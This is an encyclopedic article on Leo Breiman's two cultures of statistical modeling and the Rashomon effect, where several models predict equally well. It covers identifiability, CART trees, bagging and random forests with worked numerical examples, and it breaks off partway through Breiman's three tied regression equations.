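# The two cultures of statistical modeling and the Rashomon effect of equally accurate models

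## What a statistical model is and how two can fit equally well

In statistics and machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict the same outcomes with about the same, near-lowest error. Leo Breiman named the effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which also divided data analysts into two cultures. One assumes a model of how nature produced the data, and the other only looks for an algorithm that predicts well. If a dozen models predict equally well but each relies on different variables, good prediction alone does not show which variables matter, and anyone hoping to learn about the world from a model has to decide which one to believe.

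Breiman had worked in both cultures. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1954, taught probability theory at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then resigned to become a consultant. By his own count he consulted for thirteen years, though the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam* gives eighteen. He worked mostly on prediction problems, including air pollution, traffic, and the class of a ship from its radar return. He joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980, retired in 1993, kept publishing well after that, and died in 2005.

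The Rashomon effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. In Breiman's summary, four people witness an incident in which one person dies and another is supposedly raped, and in court they report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. The facts correspond to the data, and the accounts to the models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, borrows a definition from film scholarship that includes "the absence of evidence to elevate one above others". This absence is the film's closest parallel to statistical modeling. The witnesses' motives have no parallel, and a statistician, unlike the court, can sometimes collect more evidence.

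### From data to a fitted model

Suppose somebody wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area, and has data on four flats. The area is the input (also called a variable, predictor or covariate) and the rent is the outcome. Here, a model is a rule that predicts the outcome from the inputs. The model class is the set of candidate rules, in this case all straight lines of the form rent = a + b × area.

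Choosing among the lines requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For quantities, the usual loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted outcomes. For categories, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Fitting means searching the model class for the rule with the lowest average loss on the data. For these flats, the result is rent = 238 + 8.6 × area.

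| Floor area (m²) | Rent (€) | Prediction of the line fitted to all four flats | Prediction of a line fitted to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 496 | 487 |
| 40 | 560 | 582 | 591 |
| 50 | 700 | 668 | 654 |
| 60 | 740 | 754 | 787 |
| Average squared error | | 430 | 1,358 |

An average squared error of 430 means a typical miss of about 21 euros. That figure is too optimistic, because the line was fitted to the same four rents. A curve with four adjustable numbers could pass through all four points exactly, with a loss of zero, and still be useless for predicting the rent of a fifth flat. The relevant measure is the held-out error, the average loss on cases from the same source that were not used to fit the model. In theory, this is an average over infinitely many new cases, which machine-learning researchers call the generalization error, but in practice it has to be estimated.

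With plenty of data, the analyst sets some cases aside as a test set. With little data, cross-validation makes better use of the cases. The analyst leaves out one flat, fits the line to the rest and predicts the missing rent, then repeats this for every other flat and averages the losses. The last column of the table shows the results. The typical miss is now about 37 euros, close to double the earlier figure. On larger data sets, people usually split the cases into five or ten groups and leave out one group at a time.

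Breiman relied on such tests as a consultant. In the mid-1970s he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, using seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted his equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The false-alarm rate was too high and the project failed. In another project, he used 25,000 chemical compounds to build a decision tree that detected chlorine from a compound's mass spectrum. The tree was 95% accurate on 5,000 other compounds set aside for testing.

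The tree is one of four kinds of model that recur in this subject. The line through the four flats is a linear regression, which predicts a quantity by a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Each weight, or coefficient, is the change in the prediction when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so the coefficients can look like a list of which inputs matter. Logistic regression adapts this to yes-or-no outcomes by converting the same kind of sum, s, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of zero gives 50%, and a large positive sum gives a probability close to 100%.

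A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each case ends at one of the tree's endpoints, and the prediction there is the average outcome, or the most common category, among the training cases that reached it. A tree for the four flats with the single question "is the area under 45 m²?" predicts 530 euros if the answer is yes and 720 if it is no.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function (one common choice replaces negative values with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps that tend to lower the loss. A network may have a few dozen weights or many billions. Unlike a regression coefficient, a single weight seldom has a meaning that people can read directly.

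### Why two models tie

In a town where every flat has either both a lift and a balcony or neither, one model might predict a rent of 600 euros plus 100 for a lift, and another 600 plus 100 for a balcony. The two models give the same prediction for every flat, so data from ten million more flats in the same town would not distinguish between them.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different probability distributions for the observable data, so that someone with unlimited data could work out the true values. In a linear regression, the coefficients are identifiable only if no input is an exact weighted sum of the others, a condition that the lift and the balcony break.

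Now suppose that one flat in a hundred has a lift or a balcony but not both. In principle, data can again distinguish the two models, but they can still tie on a sample of fifty flats because there are too few cases and too much noise. The sample will probably contain no such flat, and if it contains one, that flat may be cheap for an unrelated reason, such as a noisy street. A sample of 50,000 would contain about 500 of them, and their average rents would show which feature tenants pay for.

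Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, classifies the causes around this distinction. Ties that come from small or noisy samples fade as data accumulate, but ties that come from non-identifiability persist until somebody collects a different kind of data, for instance by experiment, or adds an assumption. To measure roughly how fast the first kind fade, Parikh uses a standard result that bounds the gap between a model's error on a sample and its error in the whole population. The bound is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d measures how flexible the model class is. Analysts cannot count on a sample to rank two models whose true errors differ by less than this bound, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

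In practice the two situations can look alike. Parikh's example is a regression on two inputs with a correlation of about 0.99. Models that rely mainly on either input, or on various mixtures of the two, have nearly the same squared error, and small changes in the data can change the coefficients a lot. With a single modest sample, it's hard to tell whether to collect more data of the same kind or run a different study.

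Some ties fit neither description. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2023) constructs one with a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and no noise. The true outcome follows an S-shaped curve, sign(x)·|x|^0.366, where the exponent is (√3 − 1)/2. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of about 1.27. The best single step, a small tree that predicts one value for negative x and its opposite for positive x, has a height of about 0.73. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.041, and the tie is exact even with unlimited data. But at x = 0.1, where the true value is 0.43, the line predicts 0.13 and the step predicts 0.73. The tie exists because neither model class contains the true curve and because averaging the loss hides these differences. The two models are easy to tell apart by plotting their errors against x, which would show where each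 goes wrong. In Parikh's classification, this tie belongs with those that arise from the analyst's choices, such as a restriction to model classes that leave out the best function.

Sources disagree about whether non-identifiability belongs under the Rashomon effect. Parikh treats partial identification, an econometric term for data that can narrow a quantity only to a range, as the special case in which the tie is exact and permanent. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, keeps the two apart. It applies the Rashomon effect to many predictors of the same outcome from the same measured inputs, a set that an analyst can shrink by choosing another model class. It treats the gap between the measured inputs and whatever produced them as a separate problem. If average test scores rise, for example, pupils may have learned more or the test may have become easier, and a perfect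 predictor built on the scores would not show which had happened. Both papers accept that more data of the same kind does not resolve non-identifiability, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. The distinction is still useful because picking one model is sometimes enough for prediction but cannot close a gap in measurement.

### What tied models can disagree about

Equally accurate models may use different variables. The Rashomon Quartet, by Biecek and colleagues, is a fuller demonstration than the line and the step. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome depends on two inputs through the equation y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise. A third input, x₃, is not in the equation but has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two. They fitted a linear regression, a decision tree, a random forest (an average over many randomized trees) and a neural network. On a separate test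 set, all four explained 72.9% of the variance in the outcome, with a root-mean-square error of 0.354.

The tree used only x₁. The regression gave x₁ a coefficient more than three times that of x₂, and gave x₃ a small negative one that was not statistically significant. The forest used all three inputs, relying on x₁ about twice as heavily as on the other two. x₁ and x₂ mattered equally in the network, whose prediction rose over part of the range of x₃ and fell over another. Anyone who had only the forest would wrongly conclude that x₃ raises the outcome. The researchers arranged the tie by adjusting random seeds and settings until the scores agreed to the third or fourth decimal place, so the quartet shows that such ties are possible but not how common they are.

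On real data, models tend to be only roughly equal in accuracy. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), compared several kinds of model on credit data with 23 variables from the scoring company FICO. Logistic regression classified 73.1% of test cases correctly, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and a random forest 69.7%. Parikh reports from the same work that scrambling the values of an external risk score raised the loss of a set of boosted trees (trees fitted in sequence) by 18%. The logistic regression relied most on a measure of revolving debt, and scrambling that measure raised its loss by 23%. Whether the random forest counts as equally accurate depends on how large a gap one is willing to ignore, so researchers fix a tolerance and call all the models within it the Rashomon set.

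Tied models often give different predictions for the same case. Models that use different variables need not disagree, since the lift model and the balcony model use different inputs and agree on every flat in town. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports an experiment with 19 neural-network designs for forecasting, each trained from ten random starting points and with several settings. Of the 173 models whose error on Bitcoin prices came within 5% of the best, 75 predicted on one date that the price would rise over the following week and 98 that it would fall. This nearly even split may only reflect how hard Bitcoin is to forecast. But the models also split on Australian electricity demand, which is much easier to forecast, with a best error of 0.46 on a scale set by a naive forecast, against 2.67 for Bitcoin. Of the 332 near-best models for demand, 165 placed Queensland's next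 peak in the evening and 167 placed it on the following morning.

Models that fit equally well can also behave differently on new kinds of data. In a second town, where old blocks have lifts but no balconies, the lift model adds 100 euros to the rent and the balcony model adds nothing. Cross-validation in the first town could not have revealed this difference, because every held-out flat came from there. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021), a comment on Breiman's essay, discusses the general problem that models with indistinguishable held-out accuracy may process the data in substantially different ways. Researchers have studied this problem less than conflicting predictions. In the review by Ganesh and colleagues, 35% of the papers dealt with conflicting predictions, and only about 24% covered differences in anything other than predictions and explanations.

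These disagreements do not increase and decrease together. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in groups of 100, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training cases, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more often on individual cases. Varying the case order or dropout usually left more near-best networks, with more consistent predictions. On tabular data, varying the starting weights also tended to produce the least overlap in which inputs mattered most, even where the networks agreed on the answer. On images, the differences between the sources of randomness were smaller.

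## Unstable decision trees, bagging and random forests, 1984 to 2001

Decision trees are easy to read, but a small change in the training data can change the tree substantially. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He spent much of the 1990s on this problem. He addressed it by averaging the predictions of many trees, which improved accuracy but left no single tree to read.

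### How CART grows and prunes a tree

Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone described their method in the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, and the method and its software are both known as CART. The program starts with all the training cases in one group, called a node. It tries every question of the form "is this variable at most c?", where c is a value that occurs in the data, so N cases and p variables give at most N × p questions. It then splits the cases by their answers to the best question and repeats the search within each of the two new nodes.

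The best question is the one that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes in a node are. The usual measure is the Gini impurity, i(t) = 1 − Σ p(j|t)², where p(j|t) is the share of cases in node t that belong to class j. It is 0 for a node with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. A question that sends a share p_L of the cases in node t to a left node t_L and a share p_R to a right node t_R reduces impurity by i(t) − p_L·i(t_L) − p_R·i(t_R).

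CART doesn't choose its questions by counting errors, though that would be simpler, and the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* explains why. Suppose there are 400 cases in each of two classes. One question divides them into groups of 300 to 100 and 100 to 300, and another into groups of 200 to 400 and 200 to 0. Both leave 200 errors, but the second is better because its pure group needs no further splitting. Gini impurity reflects this difference, falling by 0.167 with the second question and 0.125 with the first.

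CART keeps splitting until every endpoint contains a single class. Like the curve through all four rents, the resulting tree fits the training cases perfectly but may predict new ones badly, so the program then prunes it. It scores each smaller tree by its error rate on the training cases plus a penalty of α for each endpoint. A branch stays only if it reduces that error rate by more than α per extra endpoint. Raising α from zero removes the least useful branches first and produces a series of ever smaller trees, and the program chooses one of them by cross-validation.

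CART took its step-by-step search from two older tree programs, AID and THAID. *Brief history of classification and regression trees* (Loh, 2015) lists pruning among CART's additions, replacing rules for when to stop splitting. Such rules can end the search too soon, because a split that helps little may allow later splits that help a lot.

In an early application, the four authors used 19 variables on each of 215 heart-attack patients to predict who would die within 30 days. The tree used only three of these variables: the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and whether the patient had sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. According to the American Mathematical Society, it was more accurate than any other known test. Breiman also successfully used a tree to study delays in criminal courts. When he presented it to a meeting of Colorado judges, one of its splits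 identified "District N" as having long delays. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that this was no surprise.

### How a near-tie changes a tree

CART searches greedily, picking each question for its immediate gain and never reconsidering it. Suppose a tree has to separate 50 expensive flats from 50 cheap ones. Of the expensive flats, 40 have a lift and 39 are near a station. Of the cheap ones, 10 have a lift and 10 are near a station. Asking about the lift reduces impurity by 0.180 and asking about the station by 0.168, so the tree starts with the lift.

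Deleting two expensive flats that have a lift but no station nearby changes the reductions to 0.175 for the lift and 0.187 for the station, so the tree starts with the station instead. Either question alone classifies about 80% of the flats correctly, but if 31 of the remaining 98 flats have one feature without the other, those 31 move to the other side of the first split. CART then chooses every later question using a different group of flats, so everything below the first split can change.

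Some ties between splits are harmless. In a widely used data set of 150 irises, splitting on whether the petal is at most 2.45 cm long separates one species perfectly from the other two. A split on petal width separates the same 50 flowers, so the rest of the tree doesn't change. Ties can also hide a variable, because one that comes a close second at every split never appears in the tree. This problem is known as masking, and Loh notes that CART computes importance scores to detect it.

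### Which procedures are unstable

Breiman (1995), in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, called a procedure stable if small changes in the data do not drastically change its equations. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996), he counted several common procedures as unstable, including CART, neural networks, MARS (which builds curves from joined straight pieces) and subset selection (linear regression restricted to the few best variables). He counted two as stable, ridge regression, which keeps every variable but shrinks the coefficients toward zero, and k-nearest-neighbor regression, which averages the outcomes of the k most similar training cases.

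Breiman tested only linear regression, using simulated data sets of 60 cases and 30 variables, 500 for each test. He compared subset selection, ridge regression and two versions of his own method, the garrote, which multiplies each ordinary coefficient by a factor chosen to limit the model's complexity. Each method produces a sequence of models from simple to complex, and the analyst has to choose one, for instance by cross-validation. Breiman defined the predictive loss as the true error of the chosen model minus that of the best model in the sequence. It averaged 10.5 for subset selection and between 3.1 and 4.3 for the other three, on a scale where noise alone contributes an error of 60. Subset selection's best model was often better than ridge regression's, but cross-validation could not reliably find it.

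He also used subset selection to fit 60 six-variable models to one of the data sets, leaving out a different case each time. Their true errors varied about ten times as much as their errors on the training data. With the garrote, the two kinds of error varied about equally. Models that fit the training data equally well may therefore differ in accuracy on new data, and an unstable procedure can pick a worse one by chance.

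Subset selection is unstable because a small change in the data can make an estimated coefficient jump. In the simplified case where the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, subset selection keeps a coefficient unchanged if its size is at least some threshold λ and otherwise sets it to zero. Ridge regression divides every coefficient by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, a change in the data that moves a coefficient from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the subset-selection estimate from 0 to 1.01, but the ridge estimate only from 0.495 to 0.505. Breiman calculated that, when the analyst chooses a model using a test set as large as the training set, the predictive loss of ridge regression stays bounded as the number of variables M grows, while that of subset selection grows like M^(1/3).

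Averaging many models smooths the jump. Breiman refitted the models 50 times, adding new random noise to the outcomes each time, and averaged the results. This cut the loss of subset selection from 10.5 to 4.9, which was still no better than the garrote. The average of many six-variable models also usually has far more than six variables, so for linear regression it made more sense to change the method itself than to average. Cutler (2010), who worked with Breiman, credits the garrote with inspiring the lasso, now a standard way to shrink coefficients and drop variables. But Breiman knew of no stable version of CART or neural networks, so he recommended averaging for those.

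### Bagging

*Bagging Predictors* (1996) gave a general recipe. The name is short for "bootstrap aggregating". For trees, it works as follows:

1. Draw N cases at random from the N training cases, putting each one back before drawing the next. The result is a bootstrap sample, in which some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Grow a tree on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Breiman used 50 trees for classification and 25 for predicting quantities.
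4. For a new case, average the trees' predictions, or take the class with the most votes.

The chance that a bootstrap sample misses a given case is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% unless N is very small.

To see why this can help, imagine an unlimited supply of training sets from the same source. Let φ be the prediction for one flat by a tree grown on one of these sets, and φ_A the average of φ over all the sets. If the true rent is y, then

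average of (y − φ)² = (y − φ_A)² + variance of φ.

A variance cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the separate predictions. The difference is the variance of the separate predictions. If three trees predict rents of 600, 700 and 800 euros for a flat that rents for 720, their average squared error is 7,067, while the average prediction of 700 has a squared error of 400. If a stable procedure predicts 690, 700 and 710 euros for the same flat, averaging reduces the squared error only from 467 to 400.

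In practice there is only one training set, and bootstrap samples only imperfectly imitate new ones. For an unstable procedure, averaging usually removes more error than this imperfection adds, but for a stable one it can remove less. In Breiman's simulations of subset selection, bagging improved models with few variables and made those with nearly all the variables worse. On six data sets, bagging a nearest-neighbor classifier left the error rate unchanged to the first decimal place. With two classes, the prediction for a case can change only if its nearest neighbor is missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples. With 100 samples, the probability of that is about 0.5%.

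In classification, voting can make a poor classifier worse. Suppose that 90% of cases with certain inputs belong to class 1. If 60% of the trees predict class 1 for these cases, an average tree is right 58% of the time and the majority vote is right 90% of the time. If only 40% of the trees predict class 1, the average tree is right 42% of the time and the vote is right only 10% of the time.

Breiman's trees were mostly accurate enough for bagging to improve them. On simulated data with three classes and a lowest possible error of 14%, bagging cut the error from 29.1% to 19.3%. It reduced the single tree's error by 6% to 77% across his classification data sets, and by 21% to 46% across those where the trees predicted quantities. Adding more trees soon stopped helping. On the simulated data, 10 trees gave an error of 21.8%, 25 gave 19.4%, and both 50 and 100 gave 19.3%.

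### From bagging to random forests

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in their textbook chapter *Random Forests*, explain this limit with a formula. If B trees each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

If B trees each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. This comes from adding B variances of σ² and B(B − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by B². Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². With σ² = 1 and B = 100, the variance is 0.406 for ρ = 0.4 and 0.109 for ρ = 0.1.

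The correlation ρ describes how the trees' predictions for the same case would vary together if one drew a new training set each time, not how similar the trees in one forest look. When a training set contains too many cheap flats, all the trees grown from it tend to predict rents that are too low, and averaging cannot remove an error that they share. According to Hastie and colleagues, ρ is typically 0.05 or lower for trees grown on bootstrap samples, so the values of 0.4 and 0.1 exaggerate the problem.

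*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) lowered the correlation between trees by limiting each split to a few variables drawn at random. The program looks for the best question among those variables. With 4 of 16 variables per split, any given variable is unavailable at three splits out of four on average, so a single strong variable can no longer dominate every tree, and variables that usually lose near-ties get used. The program grows each tree to full size without pruning.

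Others had used similar ideas before Breiman. Tin Kam Ho published random decision forests in 1995, and in work from 1998 grew each tree on a random subset of the variables. Yali Amit and Donald Geman (1997) classified handwritten digits with more than 1,000 shallow trees, choosing each split from 100 randomly drawn geometric features, and got an error rate of 0.7%. Breiman wrote that their work "provided the start for my ideas".

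Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training cases, so a random forest can be tested without separate data. Only the trees grown without a case vote on its class, and the share of cases they misclassify is the out-of-bag error. With few trees, this estimate tends to be too high because each vote uses only about a third of them, but with enough trees it is about as reliable as a test set the same size as the training set. The out-of-bag cases are also used to measure permutation importance, which is the rise in error when one variable's values are shuffled.

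Breiman gave a bound on the forest's error. For each case, take the share of trees that vote for the correct class and subtract the largest share for any wrong class. This is the margin, and the forest errs when it is negative. The strength s is the average margin over all cases, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the trees in how they do on the same cases, which is not the ρ of the variance formula. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average. It shows that the error is at most the variance of the margin divided by s², and since that variance is at most ρ̄(1 − s²),

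error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

The bound suggests aiming for accurate trees that make different mistakes, but it is a poor estimate of the error. In one of Breiman's simulations, with ten classes and 1,000 weakly informative variables, s was 0.28 and ρ̄ was 0.065, which gives a bound of 76%. The forest's actual error was 2.8%, close to the lowest possible error of 1%, even though its individual trees were wrong about 60% of the time.

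He also measured how strength and correlation change with the number of variables tried at each split. On sonar data with 60 variables, strength stopped rising at about 4 while correlation kept increasing, so error was lowest at around 4 to 8 variables and then slowly rose. On a larger set of satellite images, strength and correlation both rose slightly and error fell a little, which suggests the best number depends on the data.

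The table compares the test errors of single CART trees, bagged trees and random forests. The figures for single trees and forests come from Breiman's *Statistical Modeling*, and those for bagging from his 1996 paper. For the smaller data sets, he averaged the errors over 100 random splits, each holding out a tenth of the cases. The letters, satellite image and DNA data had separate test sets.

| Data set | Single tree (%) | Bagged trees (%) | Random forest (%) |
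|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 |

On the letter data, the forest made fewer than a third as many errors as the single tree. On the diabetes data, it improved on the single tree by only about one percentage point, and bagging did slightly better than the forest. Little further improvement was probably possible there, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had an error rate of 22.3%. The forest's advantage doesn't come from more accurate individual trees. In a similar test on the letter data, its trees had an average error rate of 19.8%, well above the pruned CART tree's.

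### Later explanations of why forests work

Breiman thought the improvement was too large to come from lower variance alone. He suspected that forests also reduce bias, the error that would remain after averaging over all possible training sets, but said he could not see how. Hastie and colleagues disagree, because all the trees in a forest come from the same random process. Their average therefore has the same bias as any one of them, so any improvement over that tree must come from lower variance.

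AdaBoost grows trees in sequence, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Like random forests, it often classifies every training case correctly. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue that this perfect fit helps both methods predict well, although many statisticians expect it to harm predictions because it also fits the noise. A fully grown tree fits a mislabeled case within a very small region, and averaging over many trees shrinks that region further, so predictions for neighboring cases are hardly affected.

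One of Breiman's earlier experiments supports this more for forests than for AdaBoost. When he changed 5% of the training labels at random, a forest's error on the breast-cancer data rose by 1.8% of its previous value, while AdaBoost's rose by 43%.

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, doubt that forests usually fit their training data perfectly. A forest of fully grown trees is sure to classify a training case correctly if the case is in more than half of the bootstrap samples. With 100 trees and two classes, the probability of this is about 99.5% for one case, but it would be only about 1% for all of 1,000 cases if they were independent. The usual number of trees therefore doesn't guarantee a perfect fit, though perfect fits may still be common, because a forest can be right about a case that most samples miss. Mentch and Zhou also object that the explanation doesn't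 explain much about why choosing variables at random should help.

Their own answer is that it works like the penalty in ridge regression or the lasso, by making the forest follow the training outcomes less closely. They measure this with degrees of freedom, (1/σ²) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), where σ² is the variance of the noise and the covariance measures how strongly each training case's prediction depends on its own outcome. Trying fewer variables per split lowers the degrees of freedom. If this is the reason, the advantage over bagging should be greatest when the data are noisy, and they found this on real and simulated data. They also built a version of subset selection that considers a random few variables at each step. In noisy problems with few variables, it could beat the lasso. Since this method contains no trees, the result is good evidence that the randomness itself accounts for some of the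 improvement.

Degrees of freedom probably don't fully explain why random forests work. In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth and colleagues (2024) varied the number of variables and the size of the forest, and found that degrees of freedom did not always track prediction error. Degrees of freedom depend only on predictions for the training cases, so the paper proposes measuring separately how much a forest smooths its predictions for training cases and for new ones.

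### What averaging gives up

Breiman wrote in 1996 that with bagged trees one loses "a simple and interpretable structure", and in 2001 he graded single trees A+ for interpretability and random forests F. He was also looking for a more stable single tree, a goal close to that of later work on optimized sparse trees.

He hoped that averaging would at least reduce the number of competing models. He cited chemists who predicted toxicity with logistic regressions cut down from 15 variables to 4. The bagged version was more stable and significantly more accurate than a single four-variable model. But *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) proves that some covariance between trees remains no matter how many are grown, because the trees reuse the same cases and tend to divide them in similar ways. Two analysts with different samples from the same source would therefore still get somewhat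 different forests.

Different kinds of ensemble can also be about equally accurate. On the letters data, Breiman got error rates of 3.4% with AdaBoost, 3.5% with a forest that splits on single variables and 3.4% with one that splits on random weighted sums of three. On handwritten zip codes the figures were 6.2%, 6.3% and 6.2%. He did not report how often these ensembles disagreed about individual cases. On the diabetes data, he computed permutation importance for both kinds of forest, and the relative importance of the variables was fairly similar. The forest in the Rashomon Quartet, however, relied on an input that was not in the true equation.

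## Breiman's Two Cultures paper and its first critics, 2001

In August 2001, *Statistical Science* published Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, with comments by four other statisticians and his rejoinder. Breiman had spent years working on decision trees, which changed with small changes in the data, and random forests, which predicted well but which nobody could interpret. In the paper, he argued that statisticians relied far too much on data models. He wrote that this reliance had produced irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions, and had kept statisticians from working on interesting new problems.

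### The case against data models

Breiman pictured nature as a black box, with inputs x going in and outcomes y coming out. An analyst may want to predict the outcomes of future inputs or learn how nature connects inputs to outcomes. Data modelers assume a formula for the box, y = f(x, random noise, parameters), estimate the parameters from the data and use the result for both purposes. Algorithmic modelers treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for a function f(x) that predicts y well. Their theory assumes only that the cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

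Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modelers and 2% were algorithmic modelers, with many more algorithmic modelers in other fields. Bradley Efron of Stanford, one of the four commenters, replied that the prediction culture there was "a lot bigger than 2%". Eloyan (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, suspects that the algorithmic share has grown since, but also has no data.

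Breiman learned from his consulting projects to judge a model by its accuracy on a test set. For the ozone forecasts, he ran large linear regressions, dropped the weaker variables, added squares and products of the rest, and selected again. The forecasts failed, but he regarded the regressions as primitive algorithmic methods, so the failure isn't evidence against data models in particular. The chlorine project is better evidence for his view. Standard classification formulas were hard to apply because mass spectra vary in length from compound to compound. Breiman studied the hallmarks of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions that apply to a spectrum of any length. The resulting tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the tree method to a friend from the Berkeley statistics department, the friend first asked what the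 model for the data was.

Breiman's central premise is that conclusions from a fitted data model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", so they may be wrong if the model represents nature poorly. His example was a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A well-known statistician fitted a linear regression of faculty salaries on 25 variables, including gender and measures of research and teaching. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance would produce a coefficient this large less than 5% of the time if gender made no difference and the model were correct. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had asked whether these data could answer the question, or what a significance test means when the sample is the entire faculty.

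An invented example shows how such a regression can mislead. Suppose a university pays $40,000 to anyone with up to 10 papers and $60,000 to anyone with 20, whatever their gender. Every woman has 10 papers, half the men have none, and the other half have 20. A linear regression then fits every salary exactly, with a base of $40,000, plus $1,000 per paper, minus $10,000 for women. The university makes no such deduction, but nothing in the regression's fit reveals the mistake.

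Kass (2021) argues in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman set an unrealistic standard by treating every data model as a claim about how nature produced the data. Kass prefers to see a model as an approximate description of regularity and variation that analysts should test for flaws before trusting. In 1964, for example, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used counts of 165 words to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 disputed *Federalist* papers. The evidence favored Madison for all 12, decisively for 10. Neither Hamilton nor Madison drew words at random from a probability distribution, but the conclusion survived checks for correlated words, influential words and errors in the data.

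Breiman next argued that the usual checks seldom reveal a bad model. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data depart from the model by more than chance would explain. Breiman once simulated a regression problem with seven dimensions and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Analysts also plot residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, to look for leftover patterns. William Cleveland, a pioneer of this method, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. The standard tests also no longer apply once an analyst has added or dropped variables in response to the data.

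Theory supports much of this. *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses* (Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, 2006), the published form of a manuscript that Breiman cited, considers small departures from a model that shrink like 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. Some tests have power against such departures in every direction but concentrate it in a few. For instance, the Kolmogorov test of whether numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1 mainly detects when the share of numbers below one half is wrong. Other tests spread their power evenly and have almost none in any particular direction. But the paper mainly aims to build tests for the departures that matter in a given problem. An analyst who suspects that pay rises faster at high publication counts can test for that, provided the data include enough people with different counts. Breiman's premise therefore holds for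 all-purpose tests but much less for targeted ones.

Algorithmic modelers face a similar limit. Their one assumption is that observations are independent, and *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) points out that no test can check this against every general form of dependence. If flats in the test set come from the same buildings as flats in the training set, the held-out error may underestimate the error for flats elsewhere.

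Instead of these checks, Breiman proposed putting the same inputs through nature's box and the model's box and comparing the outcomes, using cross-validation or a test set. He concluded that more accurate prediction goes with more reliable information about nature. As evidence, he offered a forest that predicted the survival of hepatitis patients better than logistic regression did and identified different variables as important. Another forest estimated the importance of all 4,682 genes in a lymphoma dataset from only 81 samples, with no genes discarded beforehand. But accuracy would not help with the invented salaries, because the true pay rule and the regression with its deduction for women would both predict every new salary exactly, as long as the new cases resembled the old ones. Telling them apart would require someone with a new combination of gender and papers. A woman with 20 papers,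 for instance, would earn $60,000 under the true rule but $50,000 under the regression.

### Rashomon, Occam and Bellman

Breiman drew three lessons from the recent progress of machine learning and gave each a name. "Rashomon" stood for the multiplicity of good models, and his main example was linear regression. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, or about 140,000 in his rounding. An analyst usually picks the equation with the lowest squared error, but many others generally come within 1% of it, whether the error is measured on the training data or on a test set. Breiman gave three equations that might tie in this way:

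- y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇
- y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂
- y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

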